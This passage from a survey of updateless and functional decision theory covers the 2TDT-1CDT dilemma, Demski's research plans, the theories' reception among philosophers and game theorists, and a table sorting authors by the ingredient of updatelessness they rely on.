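Dai objects that UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that agents don't have such values. A selfish person facing MacAskill's bomb could admit that, before they opened their eyes, they would have committed to taking Left, but point out that they made no such commitment and don't want to burn. They could try to resolve the conflict by going back to the values they had before they learned who they were, but then they would no longer be selfish. The infra-Bayesian reply is that the conflict is a failure of rationality, like overvaluing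 the near future, and that an agent's copies should settle it by negotiating.

A theory of logical counterfactuals wouldn't help here, because the example already states every payoff. The objection is to empirical updatelessness itself. It is stronger for people than for machines, whose designers could choose goals that don't refer to the machine.

### Two updateless agents and one CDT agent

The other problem, known as 2TDT-1CDT, has three agents, two updateless and one following CDT. Two of them, picked at random, play a prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which kind of agent the other is. In Finnveden's example, each player can pay $1 to send the other $10.

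An updateless agent has an even chance of facing the other updateless agent, whose choice will match its own. A policy of cooperating is therefore worth −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4, and defecting is worth $0, so the updateless agent cooperates. The CDT agent defects, and because it always faces an updateless agent, it gets $10. If it had been updateless too, it would have got $9.

This weakens a main argument for UDT. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would like to become more like an updateless agent before the predictor examines it, but here it would rather stay as it is. Competition may also favour CDT. If a known fraction *q* of a large population follows CDT, updateless agents earn $9 − $10*q* on average and CDT agents earn $10 − $10*q*. If successful types spread, the share of CDT agents grows to nine tenths. Cooperation then no longer pays, and once the updateless agents stop, everybody earns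 nothing.

Some of Dai's readers thought the CDT agent was merely benefiting from a false belief that it resembled the others. Dai answered that nobody needs to be wrong, since everyone can know exactly how many CDT agents there are. Another reader argued that the advantage comes from being different, and that an updateless agent with slightly unusual code might also defect. Dai replied that if small differences in code broke the link between agents' decisions, updateless agents would rarely cooperate in practice. The updateless agents could threaten to defect against everyone if anybody introduced a CDT agent, but that wouldn't stop one from arising by random mutation.

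The players observe nothing before they choose, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so being updateless makes no difference. EDT agents that recognised each other's choices as linked would lose to the CDT agent in the same way. The example therefore counts against cooperating with similar agents that one can't identify, and has little bearing on whether to judge policies by a prior.

### Demski's programme

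In a report on his work in 2025, Demski described four people who had joined his project that spring through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-wrote *Understanding Trust* with him. The group still met weekly and was open to newcomers. Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and he was seeking money for 2027 through Manifund, a charitable funding website. He also planned to mentor researchers in summer 2026 at MATS, an AI safety training programme.

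The project had made some technical progress. Self-modification always works in *Understanding Trust*, but in *Communication & Trust* the agent thinks every action has some chance of disrupting its reasoning. Demski called this change an incremental improvement.

Demski's plans for 2026 were broader than decision theory. He hoped to define agency, alignment and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) in a way that still works when an agent changes the concepts it uses to describe the world. He based most of that hope on a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, whose results also underlie Troll Bridge. But he hadn't dropped updatelessness. In May 2026 he was still editing a LessWrong summary of the approach that Macé and colleagues introduced. The summary acknowledges that ordinary UDT, in some senses, doesn't learn.

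### Reception in philosophy

The philosopher Meacham developed a version of updatelessness independently of LessWrong. His cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what, given its initial beliefs, it would have wanted to bind itself to do. The theory comes in causal and evidential versions, and neither treats the agent as an algorithm or needs logical counterfactuals. A journal received his article in 2008, before Dai's first post, and published it in 2010. Dai has since agreed that the theory seems equivalent to updateless CDT or EDT. Meacham used it mainly to answer a claim about agents who can't bind themselves, and few philosophers seem to have discussed it since.

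FDT got more attention. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), presented at a philosophy workshop, described FDT as a generalisation of UDT and credited Meacham, Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn with related ideas. The *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares (2020) under the same title. In the 2017 paper's version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts perfectly, the agent values its life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1.

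A CDT agent wants to flee if it expects to stay, and to stay if it expects to flee. Its beliefs settle only when it gives staying a probability of 0.5005. If it then decides by flipping a coin with those odds, it pays the dollar almost half the time and dies anyway. Agents following EDT or FDT stay and keep the dollar. The difference comes from treating Death's prediction as linked to the choice, not from being updateless. Soares and Levinstein's paper brought these ideas to a leading philosophy journal, but it relies on logical counterfactuals, which nobody can define. They acknowledge that a full version of FDT needs these and a measure of similarity between algorithms, and they leave both for later.

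Critics mostly responded to FDT as a whole. Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in an interview that nobody had written up these theories as precisely as CDT and EDT, so it was unclear whether they were real competitors. Dai largely accepts this. He says that nobody has found a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems, and that he dislikes writing academic papers.

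Recent papers mention FDT as an option, but few depend on it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't expose what is wrong with EDT, and note that FDT and cohesive decision theory agree with EDT about it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT through a series of cases that runs from a lesion that makes people want to smoke to Newcomb's problem. In an intermediate case, the lesion affects which decision rule people use. The paper calls FDT an interesting alternative and says it would probably agree with CDT even there, because what other people with the same rule decide doesn't matter to the smoker. The paper's challenge to anyone who rejects CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem is to say where in the series the disagreement begins.

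In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticises Levinstein and Soares for saying that CDT gets cases wrong without defining what it means for a theory to do well. He proposes judging a theory by how well people would do if everyone in a population followed it, perhaps because schools taught it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this standard is one on which each person chooses the act they believe would be best for themselves in particular. Sjölander therefore compares theories from outside, like an engineer choosing which agent to build, but people who follow his preferred theory still choose acts one at a time. Schwarz and MacAskill defend a similar division between evaluating theories and choosing acts.

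### Computer scientists who study forgetting

The clearest outside use of policy selection is in research on imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues say the most natural goal for a forgetful player is to find the ex ante optimal strategy. They refer readers to the debate over decision theories, but cite no work on UDT or FDT. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) studies how much players would gain by remembering more. The gain depends on how they reason, so the paper considers Nash, EDT and CDT equilibria. EDT and CDT equilibria differ only when a player can pass through the same information set twice, as the absent-minded driver does.

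Cooper and colleagues cite FDT among theories that are "less discussed in the literature", and describe its approach in a footnote as making the agent a cause, or something like a cause, of both its act and the prediction. They don't adopt it, and they cite Gauthier and Meacham for the idea of judging a choice from an earlier standpoint. This is good evidence that people who decline to use logical counterfactuals still want to know which policy is best beforehand.

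These researchers, however, are not entirely independent of the AI safety community. Tewolde and Vincent Conitzer thank the Cooperative AI Foundation and a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to AI safety research. Their co-authors also had money from ordinary scientific funders, including the US National Science Foundation. Game theorists were ranking complete strategies long before UDT, so this use shows that policy selection is valuable, but not that UDT deserves the credit.

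### Which ingredient do they use?

The term "updateless" makes it easy to overcount UDT's followers. Soares and Fallenstein used it for any theory that selects policies, but an agent can update first and then choose a policy. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built scores every policy on a list at each step, picks the one with the best worst case, and updates after each observation. It keeps to its earlier plan because of its unusual update rule, not because it ranks policies.

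The table sorts the main users by the most demanding ingredient they rely on.

| Ingredient | Who uses it | Where the link between policy and outcome comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy selection alone | Zinkevich and colleagues, Brown and Sandholm, Tewolde and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues | The rules of the game, or a stated dependence function |
| Empirical updatelessness | Meacham, Barnett, Macé and colleagues, Aryal and colleagues | Ordinary causes, conditional probabilities, or hypotheses about the predictor |
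| Logical updatelessness | Demski, Soto, Diffractor | Beliefs formed before the agent finishes its calculations |
| Logical counterfactuals | Yudkowsky and Soares, Levinstein and Soares | A graph or a notion of dependence that they assume |

Meulemans and colleagues' theory doesn't fit into any of these rows. They say it captures some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals, but its agents reason as EDT recommends and update on what they observe. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations but presents them as a way of cooperating with one's past self rather than as a decision theory.

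Everyone listed under logical updatelessness came to it from within the circle around LessWrong. FDT's kind of linked choice has spread further, though work that uses it doesn't always need it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), people submit strategies that can inspect one another, and some want to maximise everyone's total welfare. The paper first has each of these welfare maximisers choose the best strategy while taking the others' choices as given. It then follows FDT and treats them as making a single choice, because they all reason alike from the same evidence. Both methods lead to the same advice, which is to be generous only on certain conditions.
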